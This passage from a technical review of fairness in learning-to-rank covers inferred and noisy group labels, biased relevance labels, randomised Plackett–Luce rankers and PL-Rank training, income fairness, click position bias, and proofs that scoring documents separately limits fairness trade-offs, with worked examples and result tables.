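The exposure gap in the table is the quantity that the method minimises. It is based on top-one probabilities, not positions, so some of the improvement could come from flatter scores rather than from changes in the ranking. The results are also hard to apply to hiring because the groups include horror films, and few people would say that these deserve equal exposure in recommendations to someone who dislikes them. The method handles only two groups at a time, so it would need changes for a job search in which several ethnic groups matter.

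### Missing and inferred group labels

All these losses require a group label for every training item. DELTR also needs the label at search time, because the protected attribute is an input to the score. Film databases list genres, which can serve as group labels, but employers and lenders often can't collect data on gender or ethnicity for legal or social reasons.

Using the attribute as an input also fits poorly with a legal argument for DELTR. Zehlike and colleagues cite Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a firefighters' exam because White candidates did much better than Black ones. The court allowed employers to consider racial impact when designing a test, and Zehlike and colleagues infer that fair training is legally safer than reordering results afterwards. But a ranker with race as an input can give different scores to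 two candidates who are otherwise identical.

Some organisations infer the missing labels from names, addresses or photographs. Errors in these labels weaken a fairness penalty even when they are random. Suppose a classifier swaps the labels of the second and fifth of the six applicants. The groups' measured average exposures become 0.63 and 0.47 instead of 0.71 and 0.39. This halves the measured gap and reduces a squared penalty to about a quarter of its correct value.

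Classification errors harm small groups most. If 100 of 1,000 candidates belong to a minority and the classifier is right 90% of the time for everyone, it labels 180 people as members, and half of them are not. A ranker that used these labels to raise the minority's exposure would give much of the benefit to the majority.

In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested LinkedIn's reordering algorithm with inferred gender and ethnicity labels. They used lists of 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 riders. Gender came from published data, and crowdworkers recorded the ethnicity they perceived from photographs. The researchers then replaced these labels with ones from four combinations of tools, three based on names and one on faces.

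For the chess players, every set of inferred labels gave much less fair results than the original labels, and one was less fair than no reordering at all. One tool had labelled some highly ranked Asian men as women, so the algorithm counted them towards the women's share and moved actual women up less. The same tool labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic men, which left actual Hispanic men with a smaller share of the top places than before. Among the founders, all five people labelled as Hispanic men were White or Asian.

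NDCG stayed almost the same for the chess players whether or not reordering made the ranking fair, so an operator who monitored only relevance would miss the failure. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels unless they are extremely accurate. Their study tested reordering rather than training, but a training loss would compute its group averages from the same faulty labels.

*Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2022) uses probabilities instead of definite group labels, so five candidates who each have a 40% chance of being women count as two women. The method looks for the most relevant ranking in which each group's expected number in the top $k$ stays below a limit, with some slack. For equal representation, the slack shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$, and no method can do much better. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the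 first few places, which get the most attention.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi ran a simulation in which 40% of the minority labels and 10% of the majority labels were wrong. On a fairness score with a maximum of 1, rankings with no fairness constraint scored about 0.75. Three existing fair methods scored 0.68 or less at strict settings, while Mehrotra and Vishnoi's method scored 0.81 and kept at least 98% of the maximum relevance. On the chess data, with gender and ethnicity inferred from names, their method scored 0.67 and the same three methods scored about 0.61, all better than the unconstrained ranking. Inferred labels gave better results here than in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, but the chess test merged all non-White players into one group and used a different fairness measure.

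The guarantee assumes that the probabilities are correct and that errors for different people are independent. Neither is likely with names. Only 31% of the players to whom the tools gave more than a 75% chance of being non-White men actually were. A tool that misclassifies a surname will also make the same error for everyone who has it. The method still did best in this test, but the theorem's guarantee did not apply.

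Faulty labels also distort the measurement of fairness. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, note that counting the group labels a classifier predicts becomes unreliable when the data differs from the classifier's training data. They estimate each group's share of the results directly, which lets them audit a ranker without assigning individuals to groups. Other methods train without group labels. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (2023) raises the question of whether the groups constructed by classifiers trained this way match any that have faced discrimination, and the same doubt would apply to rankers.

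### Relevance labels that undervalue a group

Even perfect group labels don't help if the relevance labels are unfair. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023) model this unfairness with a factor $\beta$. If employers undervalue women, a woman's observed relevance is $\beta$ times her true relevance, while a man's observed relevance equals his true relevance.

Suppose the six applicants are equally good and $\beta$ is 0.6. The merit criterion sets exposures of 0.69 for the men and 0.41 for the women. This is almost as unequal as listing all the men first, yet it would score perfectly on a fairness measure based on the same labels. Requiring equal exposure would give each group 0.55, because that criterion doesn't use the relevance labels. A ranker trained with DELTR only partly avoids this problem, because its other loss term still rewards agreement with the labels.

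Vardasbi and colleagues simulated factors of 0.8 and 0.6 on several datasets and found that both relevance and merit-based fairness got worse. To correct the labels, they assume that true relevance has the same distribution in both groups and look for the $\beta$ that makes the observed distributions match. Doing this separately for each query would amount to requiring equal exposure on every query, so they pool many queries, which allows one group to be more relevant to a particular query.

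The correction worked well in the simulations, but it can't distinguish bias from a real difference. On scores from an Indian engineering entrance exam, it estimated the factor as 0.73 when the true value was 0.8, and as 0.55 when the true value was 0.6. This is most likely because the two groups' scores already differed before the researchers added any bias, and the method counted that difference as bias too. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the exam is fair, which we can't determine from the scores.

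Testing a ranker on a fixed dataset has the same limitation. Such tests also assume an attention curve, so they can't show whether employers who see more women near the top go on to interview them. The engineering and law datasets use first-year grades as the ground truth. If teachers had marked women down, a ranker that corrected for this would agree less with the grades and so score lower on relevance.

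## Training rankers that randomise their order

A ranker that returns one fixed order can't give two equally relevant items equal exposure, because one of them has to come first. Suppose candidates A and B suit a job equally well, and the first two places have exposures of 1 and 0.63. If the ranker always puts A first, B gets 37% less exposure in every search. If it instead puts either one first with equal probability in each search, both get an average exposure of (1 + 0.63)/2 ≈ 0.82.

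DELTR trains rankers that return a fixed order, whereas the methods below train a network to randomise the order by learning how often each item should come first. This also avoids the jumps in exposure that occur when two items swap places, because average exposure changes smoothly with the scores.

### Expected exposure

An item's expected exposure is the exposure it receives on average over repeated searches for the same query. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, propose that items of equal relevance should have equal expected exposure. In one of their models, a user looks at the first result and moves on to each further one with probability $\gamma$, so place $i$ has an exposure of $\gamma^{i-1}$. An ideal ranker shuffles the $m$ relevant documents among the top $m$ places, which gives each of them

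$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1-\gamma^m}{m(1-\gamma)}$$

With two relevant documents and $\gamma$ at 0.5, this target is 0.75. To score a ranker, they take the squared distance between the exposures it gives, $\varepsilon$, and the targets:

$$\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon^*\rVert^2=\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2-2\,\varepsilon^{\top}\varepsilon^*+\lVert\varepsilon^*\rVert^2$$

The first term measures disparity and grows as exposure concentrates on a few documents. The middle term reduces the distance when exposure goes to relevant documents, and the last is constant for a given query. A fixed order gives the two documents exposures of 1 and 0.5, so the distance is 1.25 − 2.25 + 1.125 = 0.125. Choosing the order by coin toss gives each document an average exposure of 0.75, which lowers the disparity to 1.125 and the distance to 0. The relevance term is 2.25 for both rankers, so an ordinary relevance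 measure scores them equally.

Shuffling the entire collection for every search would minimise disparity but make the results useless. A randomised ranker therefore needs to shuffle items of similar relevance while keeping poor matches low in the ranking.

### The Plackett–Luce model

The usual choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the list from the top. For each place, it draws one of the remaining items at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores $s$:

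$$P(\text{item } i \text{ is next})=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\ \text{remaining}}e^{s_j}}$$

The probability of a whole ranking is the product of these probabilities. For the first place, they are the same top-one probabilities that ListNet and DELTR use, but Plackett–Luce continues down the list. With two candidates, only the difference between their scores matters:

| A's score minus B's | Chance that A is first | Expected exposure of A | Expected exposure of B |
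|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.63 |

If A's relevance is 1 and B's is 0.8, exposure in proportion to merit means 0.91 for A and 0.72 for B, which a Plackett–Luce ranker produces when their scores differ by 1.07. Exposure in this ranker depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so shrinking the scores makes exposure more even. Shrinking the scores can also lower DELTR's penalty, but DELTR's sorted list, and therefore the exposure, stays the same.

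Drawing a random ranking takes little computation. The computer picks a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each item, adds $-\log(-\log u)$ to the item's score, and sorts the items from highest to lowest. If A scores 1 and B scores 0, draws of 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B change the scores to 0.81 and 1.50, so B comes first in that search. Over many searches, A comes first 73% of the time.

Randomisation also reduces the effect of small scoring errors. If an error of 0.01 separates the scores of two equal candidates, sorting gives one of them 0.37 more exposure than the other, while Plackett–Luce gives a difference of about 0.002 on average. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) proves more generally that, when exposures are scaled to add up to 1, the changes over a list of $m$ items total at most $\sqrt{m-1}$ times the largest score error. With errors of up to 0.1, this limit is 0.3 for ten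 items. For 1,000 items it is 3.2, which is too high to be useful because the total change can never exceed 2.

Plackett–Luce sampling works with the scores of any finished ranker. Diaz and colleagues applied it to the output of text search systems from a 2004 TREC evaluation and two film recommenders, and compared it with swapping random pairs of results. The sampling preserved more relevance than swapping at every level of disparity, because it rarely moves a high-scoring item far down.

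They then tested whether it helps to train for expected exposure directly, using 10,000 queries from MSLR, a Microsoft dataset that describes each query and document by 136 numbers. All the networks had two hidden layers of 256 units. They were scored by the area under the curve of relevance against disparity, where higher is better. The networks trained with ordinary pointwise and pairwise losses, then randomised, each scored 0.229, and the one trained directly for expected exposure scored 0.238.

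Direct training made a much larger difference for equal exposure between groups, scoring 0.178 compared with 0.112 and 0.108 for the ordinary losses. An ordinary ranker's scores already indicate which documents are similarly relevant, but they don't necessarily reflect group membership. The groups were three bands of PageRank, a measure of how well linked a page is, so the result is about web pages with few or many links rather than people.

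### Policy gradients with a fairness penalty

Singh and Joachims (2019), in *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking*, trained Plackett–Luce rankers with reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions and makes the rewarding ones more likely. Each sampled ranking counts as an action. Training maximises the average NDCG minus $\lambda$ times the disparity

$$\mathcal{D}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{E(G_0)}{U(G_0)}-\frac{E(G_1)}{U(G_1)}\right)$$

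where $E$ and $U$ are a group's average expected exposure and average relevance, and $G_0$ is the group with the higher relevance. They penalise only an excess for $G_0$, because a much less relevant group can get more exposure than its merit allows even at the bottom of the list.

Averaging over every possible ranking would take far too long, since ten items already have 3.6 million orders. The policy gradient estimates the average from a sample. If $\pi(r)$ is the probability of ranking $r$ and $\Delta(r)$ its reward, the gradient of the expected reward is

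$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(r)]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Delta(r)\,\nabla\log\pi(r)\bigr]$$

If A and B again have scores of 1 and 0 but only A is relevant, the order AB has a reward of 1 and BA has a reward of 0.63. The correct update to A's score is +0.07. A single sample gives +0.27 if it is AB and −0.46 if it is BA, so more than a quarter of the updates lower A's score when they should raise it. Subtracting the average reward of 0.90 from each reward changes the updates to +0.03 and +0.20. Both now raise A's score, and their mean across samples is still +0.07. Singh and Joachims subtract such a baseline and average over 10 or 25 sampled rankings.

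The method did reasonably well on relevance alone. On a dataset from Yahoo's search engine, a linear version had an NDCG@10 of 0.761, compared with 0.759 for an older linear ranker. A network with 32 hidden units reached 0.771, below the 0.790 of a ranker built from decision trees.

Singh and Joachims' most informative fairness test uses invented data. Each query has ten candidates, on average eight from a majority and two from a minority. A candidate's relevance is the sum of two features, but the second feature is always recorded as 0 for the minority. If a majority and a minority candidate both have true values of 1 and 2, a ranker that adds the recorded features scores them 3 and 1, and ranks the majority candidate above the other 88% of the time. As Singh and Joachims raised $\lambda$, the ranker learned to rely less on the faulty feature.

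They compared this with a linear regression whose results they adjusted for fairness afterwards. Strengthening the adjustment made the results less fair, because it relied on relevance estimates that already undervalued the minority. A penalty on top-one probability, like DELTR's, had little effect on disparity. The advantage of training for fairness depends on correct relevance labels. In this test only the features were faulty, so the labels could be used to detect the faults. If employers had undervalued the minority in the labels too, the penalty would have been based on the wrong target exposure.

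The test with real groups used credit records of 1,000 people in Germany, with gender as the protected attribute. The researchers made each ranking task by drawing ten people, two creditworthy and eight not. A linear ranker again traded NDCG for lower disparity, but the two alternatives failed to do so.

On the Yahoo data, a version of the penalty that compares individual documents fell to zero as $\lambda$ increased. A completely random order would also have zero penalty, because it gives every document the same exposure and so the more relevant document in a pair never has an excess. Low disparity is therefore only useful if NDCG stays high.

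### Equal on average, one-sided in a single search

A recruiter may search only once and so see only one sampled list. If two men and two women have equal scores, their expected exposures are equal, but a third of the sampled lists put two people of the same gender in the top two places. If the recruiter fills the job from a list with both men on top, equal average exposure does little to help the two women.

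*Optimizing Group-Fair Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Ex-Post Fairness* (2023) therefore requires every sampled ranking to be fair, by setting a minimum and a maximum number of top-$k$ places for each group. In this example, requiring one man and one woman in the top two would rule out lists that start with two men or two women, and randomisation could still decide who comes first.

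### PL-Rank

The basic policy gradient wastes information because it rewards or punishes a whole ranking at once. If the first document is excellent, training also makes the placement of poor documents below it more likely. *Computationally Efficient Optimization of Plackett-Luce Ranking Models for Relevance and Fairness* (Oosterhuis, 2021) first fixed this with the placement policy gradient, which credits each placement only with the reward from that place downwards.

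PL-Rank goes further and uses the Plackett–Luce formula itself. For a sampled ranking $y$ in which document $d$ is in place $r$, its more efficient version, PL-Rank-2, estimates the push on $d$'s score as

$$\sum_{k>r}\theta_k\rho_{y_k}+\sum_{k\le r}\pi(d\mid y_{<k})\Bigl(\theta_k\rho_d-\sum_{x\ge k}\theta_x\rho_{y_x}\Bigr)$$

Here $\theta_k$ is the exposure of place $k$, $\rho$ is relevance, and $\pi(d\mid y_{<k})$ is the chance of drawing $d$ for place $k$ given the documents above it. The first sum is the reward from all the documents below $d$. The second compares the reward $d$ would have brought in each place with the reward from the documents actually ranked from that place down.

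In the example where only A is relevant, the order BA gives A a push of 0.73 × (1 − 0.63) = 0.27, because A had a 73% chance of coming first and would have scored 0.37 more there. The order AB gives 0, and the average is again 0.07. Unlike the placement method, this method can also push up a relevant document that missed the top places in every sampled ranking.

Oosterhuis compared the methods on three datasets of about 30,000 queries each, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 units. The table shows DCG for the top five results after equal training times on each dataset.

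| Method | Yahoo, 100 minutes | MSLR, 120 minutes | Istella, 200 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | 11.03 | 8.21 | 18.75 |
| Placement policy gradient | 11.31 | 8.33 | 19.23 |
| PL-Rank-2 | 11.42 | 8.39 | 19.38 |

Most of the improvement comes from crediting placements separately. For fairness, Oosterhuis replaced each document's relevance in the formula with the effect of its exposure on a fairness loss. For two documents with exposures $E_1$ and $E_2$ and relevances $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, that loss is $(E_1\rho_2-E_2\rho_1)^2$, which avoids dividing by a relevance of 0. PL-Rank and the placement method both reduced this loss much faster than the basic policy gradient, but PL-Rank was only very slightly better than the placement method. One likely reason for the small difference is that every method also needed 1,000 sampled rankings to estimate exposure in the fairness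 experiments.

*Learning-to-Rank at the Speed of Sampling* (Oosterhuis, 2022) introduced a faster algorithm, which reorganises the calculation so that its running time hardly depends on the length of the ranking. With 100 sampled rankings of 100 documents on Istella, one pass through the data took 1.7 minutes instead of 27. The experiments measured only relevance.

### Training on exposure directly

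In July 2026, Oosterhuis and colleagues reported that PL-Rank's NDCG began to collapse within 250 passes through the data, on both training and test queries. The 2021 experiments had stopped after 40 passes. The algorithm stores intermediate numbers that can become extremely large or small, and the new experiments used 32-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 64-bit arithmetic in the original version.

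Their replacement treats a ranker as a source of exposure. A function estimates the expected exposure of every document, and the engineer writes any loss that depends on those exposures:

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}L(\theta_q,\rho_q)$$

Here $\theta_q$ and $\rho_q$ list the exposures and relevances of all documents for query $q$. If $L$ is minus the sum of exposure times relevance, training maximises DCG. If $L$ is the squared difference between two documents' exposure-to-relevance ratios, averaged over all pairs, training pushes exposure towards being proportional to relevance. None of the tested losses uses groups, but a group penalty would fit easily, because a group's exposure is the average of its members' exposures. Each loss takes at most three lines of code, and standard software computes the gradient.

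To estimate document $d$'s exposure, the method samples $N$ rankings. For every place in each one, it computes the chance that $d$ would have come next:

$$\theta_d\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_k\,\pi\bigl(d\mid y^{(n)}_{<k}\bigr)$$

The method considers every remaining document for each place, so one top ten sampled from 100 documents covers 955 partial rankings. Using a document's average exposure in the other samples as a baseline makes the gradient less noisy.

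The experiments used 30,000 queries from MSLR and 33,018 from Istella-S, a smaller version of Istella. All methods except PL-Rank used networks with three hidden layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 units. PL-Rank used a smaller network because it performed better with one. The table gives NDCG@10 with 100 sampled rankings per update, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | MSLR | Istella-S |
|---|---|---|
| PL-Rank | 0.456 | 0.723 |
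| Basic policy gradient with baseline | 0.477 | 0.746 |
| Placement policy gradient with baseline | 0.479 | 0.746 |
| Exposure-based | 0.482 | 0.746 |

The new method ended up less than 1% better than the placement method on MSLR and no better on Istella-S. It learned faster, needing about 2,500 passes through the data instead of 7,500. With only two sampled rankings per update, it did slightly worse than the placement method.

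Fairness did not improve meaningfully. With 100 samples, the ratio loss on MSLR was 28.1 for the exposure-based method and 28.2 for the placement method, and two other fairness losses were equally close. The paper doesn't report NDCG for these rankers, so any loss in relevance is unknown. The method's practical benefit for fairness is that it is easier to program.

Oosterhuis and colleagues also disclose in an addendum that their results come from a faulty formula. The published gradient subtracts the baseline for each place in the top ten but ignores the possibility that the document is outside the top ten. Suppose a document has an expected exposure of 0.30, and a change in its score moves 0.1 of probability from outside the top ten to tenth place. Tenth place has an exposure of 0.29, so the document's expected exposure rises by 0.1 × 0.29 = 0.029. The faulty formula gives 0.1 × (0.29 −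 0.30) = −0.001 and would push the document down. They corrected the formula and the code but had no time to repeat the experiments, so it isn't known whether the corrected method learns faster or slower.

### When exposure and income differ

Equal exposure doesn't guarantee equal benefit. Suppose two equally good restaurants take turns in first place, A at lunchtime and B in mid-afternoon. First place gives 1 unit of exposure and second place gives 0.63, so each restaurant receives 1.63 in total. But if a unit of exposure earns 1 at lunchtime and 0.2 in mid-afternoon, A earns 1 + 0.63 × 0.2 = 1.13 and B earns 0.63 + 0.2 = 0.83, so A earns 36% more.

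Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exposure*, therefore propose income fairness, which requires each item's accumulated income to be proportional to its relevance. Income here means any measurable benefit, such as orders or revenue. They compute it as exposure times unit income, which can depend on the item, the query and the time. Unfairness is the average over all pairs of items of

$$\bigl(I_x R_y-I_y R_x\bigr)^2$$

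where $I$ is income so far and $R$ is relevance. If both restaurants have a relevance of 1, their unfairness after one day is (1.13 − 0.83)² = 0.09.

Their algorithm, DIDRF, doesn't train a randomised ranker. It keeps a record of past income and fills each new list from the top, choosing the item that adds most to relevance plus a weighted fairness gain. The main part of that gain is proportional to

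$$R_d\sum_e I_eR_e-I_d\sum_e R_e^2$$

which is positive for items that have earned less than their relevance deserves. For the restaurants it is −0.30 for A and +0.30 for B, so with a large enough fairness weight B gets the next lunchtime slot. A further term reduces the gain when one placement would overcompensate an item.

Standard ranking benchmarks don't include income, so Li and colleagues arbitrarily assigned income patterns to documents from MSLR and a smaller dataset, MQ2008. They took the patterns from 675 advertising campaigns and 50,000 products in an online shop. The table shows results with known relevance over 10,000 simulated rankings, with each fair method at its fairest setting. Relevance is shown as a percentage of the score for sorting by true relevance, and unfairness can be compared only within a column.

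| Method | Relevance, MQ2008 with advertising | Unfairness | Relevance, MSLR with shop | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by relevance | 100% | 24.2 | 100% | 3.04 |
| Random order | 53% | 25.1 | 40% | 1.73 |
| MCFair | 86% | 1.34 | 65% | 1.10 |
| FairK | 86% | 1.92 | 69% | 1.07 |
| DIDRF | 88% | 1.21 | 89% | 1.01 |

MCFair and FairK also choose each ranking by its effect on fairness. DIDRF was only slightly fairer than the better of the two on each dataset, but it kept far more relevance on MSLR. When the researchers gave every item the same unit income, which turns income fairness back into exposure fairness, DIDRF still had the lowest unfairness by a small margin.

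These experiments don't test the paper's premise that fair exposure leaves incomes unfair. Li and colleagues adapted all the competing methods to income, so the main comparison includes no ranker that equalises only exposure. The algorithm is also given each item's unit income in advance, which a real service would have to predict.

It is debatable whether a ranker should even out every difference in income. In the restaurant example, the ranker itself caused the gap by giving A the valuable hours. If B earned less per view because its prices were low, equal income would require more exposure for B at A's expense. With two places and two restaurants, the ranker could give B at most 1.6 times A's exposure, so it couldn't equalise their incomes if B earned half as much per view as A.

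### Learning from clicks

All these criteria except equal exposure need relevance estimates, and a working search engine gets most of its evidence of relevance from clicks. Users can click only on what they see, so Li and colleagues model the chance of a click as the chance that the user examines the item times the chance that it is relevant. Users are less likely to examine items lower in the ranking, which is known as position bias.

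Suppose results A and B are each relevant to half of all users, and A is ranked first and B second in 1,000 searches. A gets about 500 clicks. Users look at second place only 63% of the time, so B gets about 315. If the engine treats clicks per search as a measure of relevance, it estimates 0.5 for A and 0.315 for B. Exposure in proportion to these estimates is 1 to 0.63, which the fixed order already provides, so the order would pass a merit-based fairness test even though B is as relevant as A.

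To correct for this, the engine divides B's 315 clicks by the roughly 630 times users examined it, which gives 0.5. This works only if the engine has the right figure for how often users examine each place. If users examined second place 40% of the time but the engine used 63%, B would get 200 clicks and an estimate of 0.32. Items that never appear get no clicks, so DIDRF adds a bonus for uncertainty to its relevance estimates. For an item with an estimate of 0.5, the bonus is 0.25 after 3 units of exposure and 0.05 after 99. The fairness calculation leaves the bonus out, so that an item's fair share of income doesn't rise just because little is known about it.

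FairCo, an earlier method that Morik, Singh and colleagues developed in 2020, tracks how far each group of items has fallen behind in exposure and raises that group's items in later rankings. Oosterhuis summarises their results as showing that an engine has to update its rankings continuously as clicks come in to prevent very unfair exposure. *Policy-Gradient Training of Fair and Unbiased Ranking Functions* (2019) instead trains a Plackett–Luce ranker from biased and noisy feedback, with fairness constraints that apply over many rankings.

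When DIDRF had to estimate relevance from clicks, it still kept 88% of the maximum relevance on MQ2008, but unfairness rose from 1.21 to 1.50. On MSLR, its relevance fell from 89% to 45%, and even sorting by estimated relevance reached only 51%. The version of FairCo adapted to income reached 40%, about the same as a random order. A method that has to learn relevance and correct exposure at the same time can therefore lose nearly all the benefit of ranking.

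### Simulated users and small networks

The simulated users in the DIDRF experiments examine results with exactly the probabilities the algorithm assumes, and their behaviour doesn't change when the order does. Real users might examine results differently when a familiar item moves from first place to fifth between two searches, or might trust the engine less. The researchers also set the link between exposure and income themselves.

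There is little evidence about how randomised rankers affect protected groups. Of the experiments described here, only the German credit test included a protected group, and it used a linear model and artificial queries. Most of the others compare individual web documents that nobody has a fairness claim about.

The networks are also tiny by the standards of text search. The largest, in the 2026 exposure experiments, has fewer than 900,000 weights, under 1% of BERT-Base. It receives a list of 136 or 220 ready-made numbers per document and never reads the text. None of these experiments trained a cross-encoder or dual encoder to randomise its order. (The TREC test came closest, but it only shuffled the output of finished text search systems.)

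The formulas require only a score for each document, so they could be used to train a cross-encoder or a dual encoder. Sampling a ranking requires scores for all the candidates, as in other list-wise training. This would take a lot of computation with a cross-encoder, but little with a dual encoder that has fixed passage vectors, such as CODER.

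## Whether fairness must cost relevance, and whether reordering afterwards does as well

Every ranker described so far gives each document its own score and sorts by it, sometimes after adding random noise. Sorting by a good score maximises relevance, because each document's contribution depends on its own relevance and position. Fairness between groups also depends on which other documents are in the list. In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove that scoring documents separately therefore sometimes can't achieve the best trade-off between fairness and relevance, however well the ranker is trained.

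### The limits of scoring documents separately

Singh and colleagues give the ranker ideal conditions. It knows every document's true relevance and group, and it has unlimited training data, so any shortfall must come from scoring itself. They rate a ranking by

$$T_\alpha=\alpha\,U-(1-\alpha)\,V$$

where $U$ is the sum of each document's exposure times its relevance. $V$ is the unfairness, the absolute difference between the two groups' averages of that same product. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only fairness counts, to 1, where only relevance does.

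They call $U$ and $V$ scorable if, for any collection of documents and any way of drawing candidate lists from it, some scoring function achieves the highest possible average $T_\alpha$. The function can be tailored to the collection but must be fixed before a particular list arrives. Their first theorem is that $U$ and $V$ are not scorable for any $\alpha$ below 1, given a mild condition on the exposures that the usual logarithmic exposures meet.

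The simplest counterexample has only two kinds of candidate, women and men, all equally relevant. Every order then has the same $U$, so only unfairness matters. A scoring function can put the women first or the men first, and it has to do the same for every list. With three candidates and exposures of 1, 0.63 and 0.50, the unfairness is:

| Candidates | Women first | Men first | Lone candidate in second place |
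|---|---|---|---|
| One woman, two men | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Two women, one man | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

Putting the smaller group first is always worse than putting the larger group first, and which group is smaller changes from list to list. If both lists are equally common, either scoring function averages 0.375. A method that looks at the whole list before choosing an order gets 0.12 on both lists, with no loss of relevance.

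Giving everyone the same score and breaking ties at random lowers the average to 0.29. A second theorem shows that random scores, including those of the Plackett–Luce model, can't close the gap completely. This theorem is about the average unfairness of individual sampled lists, whereas the work on expected exposure averages exposure across the lists before measuring unfairness. By that measure, a random order is perfectly fair in this example, which is then no longer a counterexample, so the theorem matters most for searches that nobody repeats.

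Singh and colleagues also built an example in which fairness only has to hold on average across queries. It has five kinds of document and lists of eight. The highest possible relevance was 13.36. The best scoring function that removed all unfairness reached 11.75, while choosing an order for each list reached 13.21, also with no unfairness. Complete fairness cost 12% of relevance in the first case and 1% in the second. (At the two settings that favour relevance most strongly without ignoring fairness, the supposed optimum is slightly worse than the best scoring function. That is impossible, so the published table contains some error.)

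### Why neutrality is different

The result doesn't apply to the neutrality of text. If we measure relevance by DCG and add up neutrality $\omega$ with the same position weights, the combined objective is

$$\sum_i \frac{\alpha\,\mathrm{rel}(d_i)+(1-\alpha)\,\omega(d_i)}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

Each document contributes separately, so sorting by $\alpha\,\mathrm{rel}+(1-\alpha)\,\omega$ gives the best possible order. NFaiRR also divides by the best neutrality available for the query, which only changes the balance between the two terms from query to query. For the governor query, a ranker that scores passages separately can in principle do as well as any method that uses the whole list.

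Singh and colleagues name another exception, which is fairness defined as a property of the scores themselves. For example, a definition may require that a score not reveal the document's group. AdvBert's adversarial training has a similar aim.

A list-wise loss doesn't avoid the problem. CODER learns from whole lists but still scores each passage separately once trained. The theorem would not apply to a network that processed all the candidates together before scoring any of them.

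### Reordering compared with Plackett–Luce training

Checking every possible order for each search isn't practical, so Singh and colleagues tested two shortcuts. The greedy method sorts each group's documents by relevance, then fills the list from the top, each time comparing the groups' best remaining documents and adding the one that gives the better trade-off so far. Beam search does the same but keeps several partial lists (four worked best), so it can recover from early choices that turn out to be poor.

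On the synthetic data, a Plackett–Luce ranker trained to balance fairness and relevance did no better than the best fixed scoring function. Greedy reordering did better, and beam search came even closer to the optimum.

The tests on real data are less clear because the methods first had to estimate relevance. On COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants, reordering gave better trade-offs between risk scores and fairness to Black and White defendants than the Plackett–Luce ranker did. But reordering used relevance estimates from an ensemble of decision trees, while the Plackett–Luce ranker was linear. Singh and colleagues tried both kinds of estimate on film ratings, and reordering performed about the same as Plackett–Luce with a linear model and better only with the trees. On German credit records, reordering did better even with a simple logistic regression. Part of its advantage on real data may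 therefore come from better relevance estimates, though being able to use whatever relevance model is best is still a practical benefit of reordering. None of these tests used a neural text ranker.

### The cost of removing group information

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, study classifiers that give a yes-or-no answer. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the right answer is yes. If a classifier says yes equally often for both groups, their error rates must satisfy

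$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;|\,\text{base rate}_0-\text{base rate}_1\,|$$

In the US census data they use, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. A classifier that labels 20% of each group as high earners must miss at least 11.0% of the men and wrongly include at least 8.7% of the women. These error rates add up to at least 19.7 percentage points, the difference between the two base rates. Choosing a different share for both groups can shift errors between them but can't reduce the total below 19.7 points.

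If a network's vectors contain no information about the group, any classifier that uses them will give both groups positive predictions at the same rate, so the limit holds however good the classifier is. The limit is zero when the groups have equal base rates. If the groups still receive positive predictions at different rates, the limit falls by the difference between those rates.

Zhao and Gordon trained a network with an adversary of increasing weight. The last column of the table is calculated from their formula.

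| Adversary's weight | Overall error | Gap in "yes" answers | Sum of the groups' errors | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 |

A weight of 5 removed five-sixths of the gap and raised the overall error by less than one percentage point. The lowest possible sum rose by 0.157, but the actual sum rose by only 0.020, because the untreated network was already making many more errors than the limit requires. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 hardly narrowed the gap and added 3.5 percentage points to the error, an increase the theorem doesn't explain, since the limit barely moved.

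Other kinds of fairness don't have this conflict. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates for both groups. A perfect classifier satisfies it because it makes no errors in either group. Likewise, if fairness means equal search quality for queries about men and queries about women, a perfect ranker would be fair.

### From classification to ranking

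The theorem carries over to ranking if we treat a place in the top $k$ as a yes. Suppose 20 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women suit a job. A score independent of gender will put about 15 men and 15 women in the top 30, so at most 25 of the 30 are suitable, although 30 suitable people were available. At best, five suitable men (10% of the men) miss out and five unsuitable women (10% of the women) get in. These error rates add up to 20 percentage points, the difference between the base rates of 40% and 20%.

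The top ten, though, would contain about five men and five women, and all of them could be suitable. In this example, fairness and relevance only conflict below 20th place. A search engine shows the top of a long list, so it may lose no relevance when each group has enough good candidates.

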